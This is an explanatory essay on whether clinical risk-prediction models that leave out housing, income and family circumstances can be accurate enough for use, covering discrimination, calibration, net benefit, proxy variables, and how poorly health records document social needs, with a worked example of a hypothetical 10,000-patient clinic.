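# Can health prediction models that leave out housing, income and family life be accurate enough for clinical use?

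## What these models predict, what they leave out, and what "accurate enough" means

A clinical prediction model is a formula or algorithm that uses a patient's data to estimate the probability of a future event, such as a heart attack, an emergency return to hospital, or death. Doctors and health systems use these estimates to decide who gets a drug, a further test, a call from a nurse or a longer stay. Most of these models use medical facts such as age, diagnoses, blood results, prescriptions and earlier visits. They include little or no information about whether the patient has a stable home, enough money for food, or a relative who can help at night. All of these affect health, and researchers disagree about how much accuracy a model loses without them, which patients are affected, and whether a clinician who knows the patient can compensate.

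### From past records to a new patient

Work on a model should start with the decision it will inform. In *Developing clinical prediction models*, Efthimiou, Seo and colleagues (2024) advise a team to define that decision before touching any data, along with the patients the model is for, the outcome, the care setting and the user. The team then takes the records of past patients whose outcomes are known and picks predictors, which must be facts a clinician would have had at the moment of prediction. A statistical procedure weights each predictor so that the resulting probabilities fit what happened to those patients as closely as possible. Machine-learning methods replace the weighted sum with something more flexible, but the logic is much the same. A formula can also fit chance patterns in one dataset, which is called overfitting, so the team has to check it on patients whose records weren't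 used in the fitting, ideally from another place or a later period. After that, anyone can enter a new patient's values and get a probability.

The PREVENT equations, which the American Heart Association developed in 2023, predict a patient's probability of cardiovascular disease in the next ten years. A doctor enters the patient's sex, age, total and HDL cholesterol, systolic blood pressure, kidney function, diabetes and smoking status, and any treatment with blood pressure drugs or statins. Krishnan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic examination of the PREVENT equations for cardiovascular disease risk*, ran the equations for hypothetical people with average values. Between ages 30 and 79, the predicted risk rises from 0.3% to 17.4% for a woman and from 0.7% to 22.8% for a man. The 2025 US blood pressure guideline uses 7.5% as a threshold for starting medication, which the average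 woman reaches at 68 and the average man at 63.

PREVENT does have an optional social input, the Social Deprivation Index, which combines several measures of disadvantage in a neighbourhood into a single score. Krishnan and colleagues calculated that, for the average 50-year-old woman, moving from the least to the most deprived tenth of areas raises the ten-year risk from 1.6% to 2.0%. Moving her systolic pressure from 90 to 200 raises it from 1.4% to 8.2%. Poverty may matter more to the heart than this comparison suggests. The index comes from the patient's ZIP code, according to *Prognostic value of PREVENT, PCE, and social determinants of health*, so a comfortable retiree and a neighbour facing eviction get the same score. The equations also already include blood pressure, smoking and diabetes, through which poverty may do some of its harm.

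Developers don't add better social information partly because a model can only use what the clinic has available. Efthimiou and colleagues cite a review in which 44 of 75 prognostic models for multiple sclerosis needed predictors that primary care or an ordinary hospital would be unlikely to measure. Most clinics would be unlikely to measure income either.

### Social facts, and where they sit

Social determinants of health are the non-medical conditions of a person's life that affect their health, such as income, housing, education, work and family support. The US health department sorts them into five domains: economic stability, education, health care, the neighbourhood and built environment, and the social and community context. The World Health Organization's definition, quoted in *Toward standardization, harmonization, and integration of social determinants of health data*, also includes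 the economic policies and political systems that shape those conditions.

A social need is a problem that a particular patient has now, such as lacking food, transport or stable housing. Some researchers define the term more narrowly. *Racial, Ethnic, and Sex Differences in Social Risks and Social Needs Concordance*, a study of US veterans, calls the adverse condition itself a "social risk" and counts it as a "need" only if the patient sees it as one and wants help with it. The distinction matters in practice because earlier studies found that noticeably fewer people ask for support than report a risk. A model that correctly identifies people in unstable housing does not necessarily identify people who would accept a housing referral.

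Researchers measure social conditions at the individual or area level. Individual-level measures describe the patient and come from surveys, registers or clinical notes. Area-level measures describe the neighbourhood and give everyone who lives there the same value. Area-level data are far easier to get because researchers need only the patient's postcode.

Most models read only the structured data in the electronic health record, the digital file that a hospital or practice keeps on a patient. These data are coded entries for diagnoses, laboratory values, prescriptions and visits. In the United States, their social content is typically limited to insurance type, preferred language, smoking and alcohol use, according to *Evaluating the Impact of Social Determinants on Health Prediction* (Yang, Kwak and colleagues, 2023). Billing codes for social circumstances exist, but clinicians have made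 little use of them. The free-text notes may hold more, for example that the patient is sleeping on a friend's sofa, or that the daughter who managed the tablets has moved away. Other circumstances go unrecorded because nobody asked or the patient preferred not to say. Yang and colleagues cite privacy worries and distrust of medicine among minority groups as reasons for not disclosing, and that distrust has a long and well-documented history.

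A model may leave out a patient's housing even though the notes mention it, in which case software that reads text might recover the information. If the record doesn't mention housing at all, someone has to ask, or the model has to rely on a proxy, which is a recorded variable that carries some of the same information. Frequent emergency visits, for example, may be a proxy for unstable housing.

### Measuring how good a prediction is

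Discrimination is a model's ability to rank patients by risk. The usual measure is the AUC, or C-statistic, which is the chance that the model gives a higher risk to a patient who has the event than to one who does not. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.0. Calibration is how closely predicted risks match observed rates. If a model is well calibrated, about 10 of every 100 patients given a 10% risk have the event.

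A model can rank patients well by risk and still underestimate that risk. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, give the example of ADNEX, which estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. They tested it on 894 women awaiting surgery, of whom 434 had cancer. ADNEX ranked the women well, with an AUC of 0.91, but its probabilities were too low on average, and there were 23% more cancers than they implied.

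A model can also be well calibrated across all patients while predicting risks that are too low for one group and too high for another. Van Calster and colleagues recommend checking calibration separately in subgroups, including those defined by variables the model leaves out. This is probably the most informative check for a model without social data.

To act on a predicted risk, a clinician needs a decision threshold, the risk above which they offer treatment or extra help. The threshold depends on the benefits and harms of intervening. In *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019) give the example of a drug that cuts the risk of a heart attack by a tenth but causes a serious side effect in one patient in a hundred. If the heart attack and the side effect are equally bad, the drug is worth taking only above a 10% risk,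 because at that risk it prevents a heart attack in 1% of patients, the same share that it harms. If the drug cut the risk by a fifth instead, the threshold would be 5%. A 10% threshold also implies that missing one true case is nine times as bad as treating one person unnecessarily.

Net benefit puts that view into a score. It credits correct alarms and subtracts false ones, weighted by their harm. *Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests* gives the formula:

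NB = TP/n − (FP/n) × pt/(1 − pt)

n is the number of patients in the study, and pt is the threshold probability. True positives (TP) are patients at or above the threshold who have the event, and false positives (FP) are those at or above it who do not. The fraction at the end is the odds at the threshold, which weights each false positive against a true positive. At a 10% threshold it equals 1/9, so nine false positives cancel one true positive.

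At that threshold, ADNEX classified 578 of the 894 women as high risk. Of these, 414 had cancer and 164 did not, so the model's net benefit is 414/894 − (164/894) × 1/9, or about 0.44. This number means little until it is compared with what surgeons could do without a model, such as giving every woman the more extensive operation meant for cancer. That policy catches all 434 cancers but leads to 460 unnecessary operations, and its net benefit is about 0.43. The small difference is equivalent to sparing about 13 women in every 100 the extensive operation without missing any more cancers.

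### Why no AUC is high enough by itself

If every ADNEX probability were divided by 100, the ranking would not change, so the AUC would stay at 0.91. But no woman's risk could exceed 1%, so nobody would reach the 10% threshold. The net benefit would fall to zero, far below that of operating extensively on everyone, which a hospital could do without a model. Real miscalibration is milder but can do harm in the same way. Van Calster and colleagues therefore conclude that no AUC is high enough to show that a model is useful, and that even good discrimination and good calibration together do not settle whether to use it. The journal version of their guidance, *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (2025), also warns that poorly performing models may lead to wrong clinical decisions.

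Two current standards take the same approach. *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) lists 27 items that a prediction study should report. These include the model's intended users and its purpose in the care pathway, any known health inequalities between social groups, the reasons for choosing each performance measure, and results for key subgroups, such as sociodemographic ones. The statement covers only reporting, so a study of a bad model can comply with it in full. *PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) is a companion tool for judging quality. It has 34 questions for appraisers, none of which sets a minimum AUC. The questions cover whether the evaluation assessed performance appropriately, for example through calibration, discrimination and net benefit, and whether the predictors would be available when the model is used. Appraisers also judge whether the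 patients, predictors and outcome match the use they have in mind.

The same caution applies to added predictive value, the improvement from adding new variables to a model that already includes the clinical data. A small rise in AUC after adding income or housing could mean that nobody's treatment would change or that a few hundred people would cross a treatment threshold, and we can't tell which from the AUC alone. Vickers and colleagues explain that any gain in net benefit is worth having in principle, but that the theory ignores the time and trouble of collecting the data. A questionnaire about money and family is less invasive than a biopsy, but it still takes staff time, and some patients will not want to answer it.

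### Accurate enough for what?

According to Moons and colleagues, prediction models support decisions about further testing, referral, treatment, hospital discharge and lifestyle changes, among other things. When considering missing social data, it helps to separate three kinds of use.

A health plan or clinic that serves a large population may use a model to choose whom to contact. Tan, Hatef and colleagues (2020), in *Including Social and Behavioral Determinants in Predictive Models*, describe systems that select people for case management, food assistance or other targeted help. If a programme has enough nurses to make 500 calls, the model has to rank the right people in the top 500. The ranking matters much more than the exact probabilities, and an unnecessary call does little harm. The serious error is missing someone who needs help. This may happen to people with no transport and no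 regular doctor, because their medical records contain little information and make them look healthy.

Treatment at a risk threshold is more demanding, because the decision depends on the predicted risk itself. Calibration is critical near the threshold, while errors far from it are mostly harmless. In the PREVENT calculations, the average 50-year-old woman's risk is 1.6% or 2.0% depending on her neighbourhood, well under the 7.5% threshold either way. For a woman in her late sixties, whose risk is already close to 7.5%, a shift of the same proportion could change whether she is prescribed treatment.

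Planning one patient's care or discharge requires information that a probability does not contain. A man whose heart failure is worsening and a man who cannot afford his tablets may both have a 30% risk of readmission, but they need different help. Clinicians have to find the contextual factor, a circumstance in the patient's life that should change the care plan, such as failing sight in someone who injects insulin. A plan that is wrong for the patient because it misses or ignores such a factor is a contextual error, even if the risk estimate was accurate. Tan and colleagues cite the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, which treat altering clinical care to accommodate social barriers as a separate activity from identifying who is at risk.

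Some researchers think leaving out social data makes these models unfit for clinical use, because clinical data give only a partial view of a patient's risk and the resulting errors may fall on people who are already badly off. Others think the medical record already contains most of the predictive information, since hardship shows up in diagnoses and emergency visits. Tan and colleagues, who favour using social data, acknowledged in 2020 that models containing them had not yet been shown to predict better than purely clinical ones. A third view is that social knowledge matters more for choosing care than for predicting risk, so a model could predict well without it, but a clinician who lacked it would still choose the wrong plan.

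## Why a missing social variable may or may not spoil a prediction

The case against leaving out social facts starts from the claim that they cause disease. In 1995 the sociologists Bruce Link and Jo Phelan proposed that social position is a "fundamental cause" of ill health. *Defining the Need for Causal Inference* explains that they meant it affects many diseases through many risk factors, because people use money, knowledge and connections to avoid illness or limit the damage. When medicine blocks one way that poverty leads to disease, others replace it. *No Socioeconomic Inequalities in Mortality among Catholic Monks* adds that the poor have had worse health wherever there are data, whether the main killers were infections or chronic diseases. The study found no such gap among monks, who live and eat together whatever family they were born into. The theory predicts this result, although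 men who choose a monastery may be unusual in other ways.

If Link and Phelan are right, a fixed list of medical risk factors is likely to miss some of the risk. Hardship can also affect a patient's health after the prediction is made. Suppose two men leave a clinic with the same blood pressure, the same prescription and therefore the same predicted risk. One takes the tablets and comes back in three months, while the other can't afford them or has no way of getting to the appointment. The model bases both predictions on the average outcome of past patients with the same readings, so it overestimates the first man's risk and underestimates the second's. Yang and colleagues cite surveys in which transport problems were a leading cause of missed or delayed appointments, and a primary care study in which patients with more social risk factors were less likely to get a mammogram or a vaccination.

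Differences in risk between social groups can remain large after adjusting for medical facts. *Mediation effect of healthy lifestyles on the association of socioeconomic status* followed US cancer survivors for an average of nine years. Those of low socioeconomic status died at about 2.5 times the rate of those of high status, after adjustment for age, sex, race, marital status, other illnesses and lifestyle. Lifestyle explained only 13.5% of the link between status and death. A model with only those adjustment variables would underestimate the risk of the poorer survivors.

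### How much of this the record already contains

Defenders of purely clinical models can accept all of that and still reply that much of the harm shows up in the medical record. Some recorded variables are mediators, or steps between a cause and an outcome. If a man's blood pressure rises because he loses his home, and the high blood pressure leads to a stroke, a model that includes his blood pressure already reflects that part of the harm.

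*A systematic review of causal pathways of socioeconomic inequalities in stroke* reports estimates of how large that part is, from 217,013 people in UK Biobank, a large British cohort. Systolic blood pressure accounted for 14–21% of the effect of socioeconomic status on stroke, body mass index for 10–11% and smoking for about 20%, though the reviewers rated the certainty of the smoking figure as very low. These shares add up to only about half of the effect, and even that total double-counts some of it because excess weight raises blood pressure. In a cohort of Australian women, smoking accounted for 6% of the effect of home ownership and 11% of the effect of education.

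Among dialysis patients, medical conditions seem to account for an even smaller share of the effect of low socioeconomic status on death. *Socioeconomic Disadvantage, All-Cause and Cause-Specific Mortality in Patients Treated With Maintenance Dialysis* found that 41% of the effect passed through none of the mediators it measured and another 29% passed through living in a remote place, which leaves less than a third for conditions such as heart disease and diabetes. But each of these studies tested only a few mediators, and a hospital record contains far more variables.

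The effect of leaving out social variables probably also depends on how far ahead the prediction extends. Yang and colleagues suggest that when a patient is critically ill, the social conditions that contributed to the illness may be less informative than the patient's current state. Recent blood results are strongly related to survival over the next week. Over ten years, hardship can damage a patient's health in ways that measurements taken at the start could not reflect.

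A recorded variable can also help as a proxy, without being part of what causes the illness. The economist Charles Manski makes this point in the American debate over whether risk models should include race. *Patient-Centered Appraisal of Race-Free Clinical Risk Assessment* (2021) gives the example of illness in the family, which may predict a patient's own illness because relatives share genes or surroundings, and the doctor doesn't need to know which. His later *What is the general Welfare?* (2025) argues more generally that a variable needs only a statistical association to be useful in prediction, even if no one understands the reasons for it. By the same reasoning, a model could do without housing if other entries in the record are associated with it closely enough, and how close they must be can be calculated.

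### A worked example with 10,000 patients

A hypothetical clinic with 10,000 patients offers a preventive drug to anyone whose risk of a heart attack or stroke over the next ten years is 10% or more. Of these patients, 2,000 have unstable housing and a 15% risk, so 300 of them will have a heart attack or stroke. The other 8,000 have stable housing and a 5% risk, which gives another 400 events, or 700 in all. A model with no information about individual patients can only give everyone the average risk of 7%, so nobody gets the drug.

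If the model uses only housing, it predicts a risk of 15% for unstably housed patients and 5% for the others, which is exactly right. The AUC is the chance that the model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who has the event than to one who doesn't, with ties counting as half. Among the 700 patients with the event, 43% are unstably housed (300/700), compared with 18% of the 9,300 without it (1,700/9,300). The model ranks a pair correctly when only the patient with the event is unstably housed, which happens in 0.43 × 0.82, or 35%, of pairs. In about 55% of pairs, both patients have the same housing status and tie. The AUC is therefore 0.35 + 0.27 = 0.62, even though housing triples the risk, nothing else in this clinic affects it, and the model uses housing perfectly.

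Suppose instead that the clinic has no housing data but does record frequent emergency visits. Frequent visitors make up 60% of the unstably housed (1,200 people) and 10% of the stably housed (800 people), and frequent visits are otherwise unrelated to risk. These 2,000 frequent visitors will have 1,200 × 15% + 800 × 5% = 220 events, so the model predicts a risk of 11% for them. The other 8,000 patients (800 unstably housed and 7,200 stably housed) will have 120 + 360 = 480 events, so the model predicts a risk of 6%.

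This second model is perfectly calibrated across the whole clinic. Of the people given a risk of 11%, 11% have the event, and of those given 6%, 6% do. But the average prediction for unstably housed patients is 0.6 × 11% + 0.4 × 6% = 9%, while their true risk is 15%. For stably housed patients, the average prediction is 6.5% and the true risk is 5%. The largest error is for the 800 unstably housed patients who rarely go to the emergency department. The model predicts a 6% risk for them, so they don't get the drug, and 120 of them have a heart attack or stroke.

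At the clinic's 10% threshold, each false positive cancels a ninth of a true positive. With the emergency-visit model, the clinic treats the 2,000 frequent visitors, of whom 220 would have the event and 1,780 would not, so the net benefit is 0.0220 − 0.1780/9 = 0.002. With the housing model, the clinic also treats 2,000 people, but 300 of them would have the event and 1,700 would not, so the net benefit is 0.0300 − 0.1700/9 = 0.011.

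| Information in the model | Predicted risks | Treated, would have the event | Treated, would not | AUC | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7% for everyone | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Emergency visits | 11% or 6% | 220 | 1,780 | 0.56 | 0.002 |
| Housing | 15% or 5% | 300 | 1,700 | 0.62 | 0.011 |

Replacing the proxy with the social variable itself raises the AUC by 0.06, a gain many journal readers would overlook, but it makes the net benefit five times as high. Both results depend on the clinic having recorded the outcome fairly, an assumption that fails for models trained on cost as a stand-in for illness.

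### When the record can replace the missing variable

Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt (2018), in *The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning*, worked out the general rule behind the example. They compared the best model that uses only the recorded variables, X, with an ideal one that also uses a missing variable, A. If f(X, A) is the true risk given both, and squared error is the measure of accuracy, then the price of the omission is

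Extra error = average over X of Var[ f(X, A) | X ]

The extra error from leaving out a variable such as housing is the spread in true risk that the variable creates among patients whose records look the same, averaged over the clinic. This error is zero if the record reveals each patient's housing exactly (a perfect proxy), or if housing makes no further difference to risk once the clinical values are known (complete mediation). Real records don't fully meet either condition, and how far they fall short has to be judged for each model.

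In the invented clinic, the extra error is 0.0016 without any information about housing and 0.0012 when the model uses emergency visits as a proxy. Frequent visits are six times as common among the unstably housed as among the stably housed, yet the proxy removes only a quarter of the loss. Of the 2,000 frequent visitors, 800 have stable homes. I suspect the result surprises people because "six times as common" sounds as if the proxy nearly identifies the unstably housed.

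Liu and colleagues also proved that a model with a small extra error can't be badly miscalibrated for any large group, even one it has no data on. But their limit on miscalibration is loose. For a group that makes up a fifth of patients, an extra error of 0.0012 allows an average miscalibration of up to 15 percentage points, while the true figure in the clinic is 6. The limit is also weaker for smaller groups, and people without stable housing are usually a small minority of a clinic's patients.

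The guarantee held up well in their main experiment. They predicted whether 48,842 Americans earned more than $50,000 a year, and leaving out race or gender made the model only slightly less calibrated for the groups concerned. But they say this depends on having plenty of data, a flexible enough model, and other variables that can roughly predict the missing one. Census-style data on education and occupation may predict gender well enough, but it is much less obvious that blood tests and diagnosis codes can do the same for eviction.

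### Strong risk factors that hardly move the AUC

An epidemiologist would call a tripled risk a strong association. Pepe, Janes and colleagues showed in *Limitations of the odds ratio* (2004) why an association of that size is still a poor way to pick out the people who will fall ill. The odds ratio is the odds of the event among people with a risk factor divided by the odds among people without it. It can also be written as

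OR = TPF/(1 − TPF) × (1 − FPF)/FPF

where TPF is the share of people with the event who have the risk factor, and FPF is the share of people without the event who have it. Take an odds ratio of 3 and suppose that 10% of the people who stay well have the factor. The second fraction is then 9, so the first must be a third, which makes TPF 25%. The factor misses three quarters of the cases. A factor with the same odds ratio that caught 80% of the cases would also flag almost 60% of the people who stay well. *Interpretation of Genetic Association Studies* extends the calculation to more extreme values: a yes-or-no marker that catches 80% of cases has an AUC of 0.76 if its odds ratio is 10, and 0.86 if it is 50. Nobody expects an odds ratio of 50 from housing.

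It's harder still to improve a model that already works. Pepe and colleagues studied two blood markers for pancreatic cancer and found that the second had an odds ratio of 2.5 even after they accounted for the first. Yet at a false-positive rate of 5%, the first marker alone detected 68% of cancers and the two together detected 71%. A social variable added to a good clinical model is like the second marker, so we should expect a negligible change in AUC even if the variable is strongly and independently linked to the outcome.

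A variable can be useful even if leaving it out barely changes a model's AUC. Cook (2007), in *Use and Misuse of the Receiver Operating Characteristic Curve in Risk Prediction*, gives an example from a study of 26,901 initially healthy women. A model with age, blood pressure, smoking and two cholesterol measures had an AUC of 0.78 for cardiovascular disease. Without blood pressure it was 0.76, and without total cholesterol it was 0.77. The standard that researchers sometimes apply to social variables would therefore rule out cholesterol too. Cook also points out that a factor that triples risk moves one patient from 1% to 3%, which doesn't change treatment, and another from 8% to 24%, which changed the recommended treatment under the guidelines of the time.

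Even a perfectly calibrated model can't reach an AUC of 1 when the outcome depends partly on chance. Cook gives a maximum AUC of 0.76 for a population with an average risk of 10%, where one person in a hundred has a risk above 40%.

### How often a better prediction changes a decision

Cook's argument shows that a small gain in AUC could matter a great deal, but not that it usually does. The best evidence on that question comes from models with and without race. Race differs from housing, but the statistical problem is the same, since developers leave out a variable that predicts the outcome and want to know how much worse the predictions are without it.

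Coots, Saghafian and colleagues (2023), in *Reevaluating the Role of Race and Ethnicity in Diabetes Screening*, used survey and laboratory data on about 18,000 US adults to build a model that predicts diabetes risk from age and body mass index alone. As in the invented clinic, the model was accurate on average but wrong for subgroups. Of the people it put at a 1% risk, about 1% had diabetes, but among the Asian Americans in that group, about 2% did. Of the White patients it put at a 2% risk, just under 1.5% had the disease.

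Guidelines imply screening anyone with a risk above roughly 1.5%. At that threshold, 84% of Asian patients and at least 93% of every other group got the same recommendation whether or not the model included race. If a screening test costs $100, adding race was worth about $1.50 a person. The gain was small because most people's risk is far from the threshold, and those near it lose little from a wrong decision, since the benefits and harms of screening are equal at the threshold.

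The same team extended the analysis to heart disease, breast cancer and lung cancer in *A Framework for Considering the Value of Race and Ethnicity* (2025). For each disease, at least 95% of decisions were the same whether or not the model included race. For heart disease, Coots and colleagues estimated that including race added 2.0 per 10,000 people to the model's net benefit, which was 388 per 10,000 without race.

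In the invented clinic, the gain from replacing emergency visits with housing is 89 per 10,000. The clinic is a favourable case, because all its patients have a risk of either 5% or 15% and the threshold lies between the two. Housing would add nothing at a threshold of 4%, where everyone would be treated under either model, or at 20%, where no one would be. Real patients are spread over the whole range of risk, so for most of them the extra information won't change the decision.

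I would not read the figure of 2.0 as an estimate for social variables in general, because Coots and colleagues assumed that the models with race were correct and that treatment helps everyone equally. Their results also change sharply when care is scarce. If a health system could give statins only to people with a risk above 12%, about the riskiest quarter, using race would bring a gain of about 80 per 10,000 among Black patients. The cut-off then depends on supply, and people below it may lose a good deal. A programme with enough nurses for 500 calls rations care in the same way, so missing social data could do more harm there than in a statin decision.

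### Predicting risk and knowing what would help

A proxy can predict risk very well even when changing it does nothing to lower that risk. Suppose the clinic with the emergency-visit model tried to lower its patients' risk by opening in the evenings, and this halved their emergency visits. In the example, this would prevent no heart attacks, because the visits were only a sign of unstable housing.

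Housing looks like a better target, but the clinic's data can't confirm that either. If unstable housing causes the whole difference in risk, and a secure home would undo it, then housing all 2,000 patients would cut their risk from 15% to 5% and prevent 200 events. If the difference arises because people with failing health lose their jobs and then their homes, rehousing them might prevent very few events. Both explanations fit the same 10,000 records, with the same AUC, calibration and net benefit. Manski is right that risk assessment doesn't need causal analysis, but a clinic does need it to choose a remedy.

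The mediators that let a model do without social data aren't necessarily the best place to intervene. *Desperately Seeking Intersectionality in Digital Health Disparity Research* concludes from Link and Phelan's theory that changing one risk factor, such as body mass index, will have limited impact because the underlying disadvantage continues to affect health through the others. This seems plausible as a claim about the gap between rich and poor, but it's no reason to withhold a blood pressure tablet from a poor patient, who benefits from lower blood pressure as much as anyone else.

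Net benefit doesn't account for this, because it counts a correctly identified patient as a success on the assumption that the treatment will work as usual. The treatment may not work as usual for a patient who sleeps in a car and has nowhere to keep the tablets. Yang and colleagues describe health insurers that pay ride-hailing companies to take patients to appointments, and cite evidence that these schemes have reduced costs and urgent care visits. To set up such a scheme, an insurer needs to know which patients have no car, whether or not that information raises the model's AUC.

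### Whether to check models by group or by social condition

Most research on fairness in machine learning compares a model's results across race, sex and age. Tang, London and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Sensitive Attributes, ML Fairness Should Quantify Structural Injustice via Social Determinants*, argue that it should also measure people's living conditions, because members of one group can live in very different circumstances and neighbours from different groups can face the same obstacles. They add that governments and health systems can change these conditions, such as the air quality or school funding in a zip code.

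The paper's main medical evidence, and its strongest point, comes from about 45,000 patients of OSF HealthCare, a US hospital network. White women in the network's most deprived areas had their first breast cancer screening on average more than three years later than White women in its least deprived areas, although the network applies the same guideline everywhere. A comparison by race and sex could not have shown this difference, because all the women were in the same category.

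The rest of the evidence is weaker. Tang and colleagues show that Black women in California earn a median of $38,000 in the least deprived areas and $18,800 in the most deprived, but a deprivation index is designed to identify poor areas, so a large gap was guaranteed. They also simulated 10,000 screenings in a deprived region and found that early detections rose from 1,367 to 1,461 when women there started screening at the ages typical of a richer region. The simulation counts a detection as early whenever the first screening comes no later than the cancer, so starting younger was bound to raise the number. They say the simulation supports no causal claims.

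Suppose that 40% of one ethnic group in the invented clinic have unstable housing. The group's true risk is 0.4 × 15% + 0.6 × 5% = 9%, but the emergency-visit model predicts an average of 0.4 × 9% + 0.6 × 6.5% = 7.5%. An audit by ethnicity would show an error of 1.5 percentage points, while an audit by housing would show the full 6-point error for patients with unstable housing. If unstable housing is no more common in the group than in the clinic as a whole, the audit by ethnicity would show no error. So far, Tang and colleagues are right that group labels can hide most of the problem.

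They define a social determinant, however, as a feature of a place, an institution or a policy that everyone there shares, so a patient's own income or eviction doesn't qualify. That is narrower than the usual meaning in medicine, and it weakens their case for checking clinical models. If 40% of the people in a district are unstably housed, an audit by district shows the same 1.5-point error as the audit by ethnicity, again because most people in the group aren't the ones the model gets wrong.

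Replacing group labels with social measures doesn't work either, at least with the measures researchers usually have. Coots and colleagues tried something close to this in their diabetes study, leaving out race but adding income, health insurance and food security, along with family history, waist size and several other variables. The errors still differed by race. Three survey questions on hardship give only a crude summary of a person's circumstances, so better measures might have helped more. The philosophical paper *The indispensability of race in medicine* argues that some differences would remain anyway, because race stays correlated with health after researchers control for socioeconomic status. It adds that epidemiologists who ignored race could report that people who breathe dirty air get asthma, but not that racism has put more Black people in places with dirty air.

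Tang and colleagues also answer the objection that a social determinant is, technically, just another attribute to sort people by. They reply that social conditions differ in kind from identities because policy can change them. That difference matters when deciding what to do about an error, but I think the objection is correct when it comes to finding one, because the calculation is the same whether patients are grouped by race or by housing. A careful evaluator would run it both ways, and the audit by housing requires data on each patient's own housing, at least in the sample used for the check.

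## What health records contain about patients' lives

A hospital can check how well its models work for patients in different housing situations only if staff have recorded those situations. For *Are hospitals capturing Social Determinants of Health in patient health records?* (2026), the epidemiologist Namneet Sandhu and colleagues in Calgary, Canada, examined the electronic records of 10,659 admissions to four hospitals between 2017 and 2022. They counted how often staff had documented nine social facts: immigrant status, refugee status, ethnicity, marital status, employment, financial strain, homelessness, living alone and gender identity. Marital status was documented most often, followed by homelessness and living alone. Refugee status, immigrant status and ethnicity were among the least often documented.

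The details staff recorded look much like a discharge checklist. Staff have to know whether a patient has a home to go to and whether anyone will be there, but they can discharge someone without learning that the person came to Canada as a refugee. They also documented more about patients who were older, stayed longer or had more chronic conditions.

A field can mislead even when it is filled in for most patients. Martin, D'Souza and colleagues compared coded fields with free-text notes for Calgary inpatients in *Extracting Social Determinants of Health from Inpatient Electronic Medical Records* (2024). Among patients who lived alone, 12% were coded as having a partner, so marital status does not reliably show whether anyone is at home to help. The notes also recorded more than twice as many language barriers as the coded data.

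Other countries have different gaps. In British primary care, *Identifying social factors amongst older individuals in linked electronic health records* (2017) found that the completeness of data on social factors ranged from 1.6% for immigration status to about 82% for deprivation. In China, *Feasibility Assessment of Extracting Social Determinants of Health From Electronic Medical Records* (2026) found only 25 of 50 social features in hospital records, and hospitals differed widely.

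### Diagnosis codes for social problems

ICD-10, the international classification of diseases, includes billing codes for social circumstances, called "Z codes", such as Z59.0 for homelessness. A model could use them as easily as a code for diabetes, but they are rarely recorded. In *Characterizing emergency clinician engagement with social drivers of health data* (2026), 620 of 17,103 US emergency encounters (3.6%) had a Z code, while 10,670 (62%) had a social worker's note. A note doesn't prove that the patient had a social problem, but the codes probably missed many patients who did.

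The share of patients with a documented social need is higher when researchers count a whole year of care instead of a single visit. In *Development of a Social Risk Score in the Electronic Health Record*, Hatef, Chang and colleagues (2024) found that 8–12% of patients in the Johns Hopkins health system had at least one documented social need each year, with nearly all needs identified from codes. Most of those patients lived in fairly well-off neighbourhoods.

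Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people, recommended that hospitals screen inpatients for social needs in 2023 and required it in 2024. In *Impact of centers for Medicare & Medicaid services screening mandate*, Santiago, Steele and colleagues (2025) tracked Z codes for social needs at 1,039 hospitals, which handle about 40% of US inpatient discharges. They concluded that the mandate probably led to a modest rise in the codes' use. Teaching and urban hospitals already used the codes more than other hospitals, and the gap widened.

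The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services soon dropped the requirement. Its hospital payment rule for fiscal year 2026, issued in summer 2025, removed two measures from the quality-reporting programme for inpatient care, the share of patients a hospital screened and the share of those screened who had a need. Hospitals may go on screening, but British experience suggests that recording will decline. The government paid family doctors to record ethnicity from 2006 to 2011, and *Identifying social factors amongst older individuals* found signs of a decline after the payments stopped. US emergency departments also respond to regulation. In *Documentation of Adverse Social Drivers of Health in US Emergency Departments* (2025), 84–94% of departments required staff to document the results of screening driven by regulation, compared with 57–69% for core social screening.

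### What a missing code means

A model usually treats a missing code as a "no", which can mislabel homeless people as housed. *Association Between Homelessness and Mental Healthcare Utilization Among People With Addictions* (2026) reports the accuracy of a definition of homelessness based on a year of hospital and emergency codes in Alberta, Canada. The definition has a specificity of 99.9%, so it almost never labels a housed person as homeless, but its sensitivity is only 19–36%, which means it misses 64–81% of homeless people.

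Suppose that 200 of a hospital's 10,000 patients are homeless and the codes identify 30% of them. The codes then label 60 patients correctly and about 10 incorrectly, so about 86% of patients with the code are homeless. Among the 9,930 patients without it, 140 are homeless, so a missing code lowers the chance of homelessness only from 2% to 1.4%.

In 2018, Canada made it compulsory for hospitals to code homelessness. *Opportunities to Enhance Coding of Homelessness in Canadian Hospital Administrative Data* (Richard, 2025) reports that the mandate more than doubled the number of cases hospitals identified, but that they still miss 25%. Two thirds of the patients with the code had been homeless in the past but were not at the time. At those rates, a hospital with 200 homeless patients would label 150 of them, along with 300 patients who are now housed. A risk model could still use the label,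 since past homelessness may well predict illness, but a discharge planner who relied on it to identify patients with nowhere to live would be wrong about two thirds of those labelled.

Suppose the housing codes at the invented clinic from the previous section identify only 600 of the 2,000 unstably housed patients and mislabel no one else. The model correctly gives those 600 a risk of 15%. It gives everyone else a risk of 6.5%, which is under the treatment threshold. That group includes the other 1,400 unstably housed patients, 210 of whom go on to have a heart attack or stroke without having been offered the drug.

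The model with the code has an AUC of 0.54, lower than the 0.56 of the model that used emergency visits. Its net benefit is slightly higher, at 0.003 compared with 0.002, because everyone it selects is at high risk. The low AUC shows that the code adds little as a predictor, but it doesn't show that housing is unimportant. With complete data, the same clinic had a net benefit of 0.011.

### When the sickest patients have the fullest records

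The Calgary pattern, in which sicker patients have more social information on file, causes a further problem. Suppose the 600 coded patients are the sickest of the unstably housed and have a 25% risk. They account for 150 of the 300 events among the unstably housed, so the other 1,400 have a risk of about 11%. The model assigns a 25% risk to patients with the housing code and about 6% to everyone else, which is too low for those 1,400 and puts them below the threshold.

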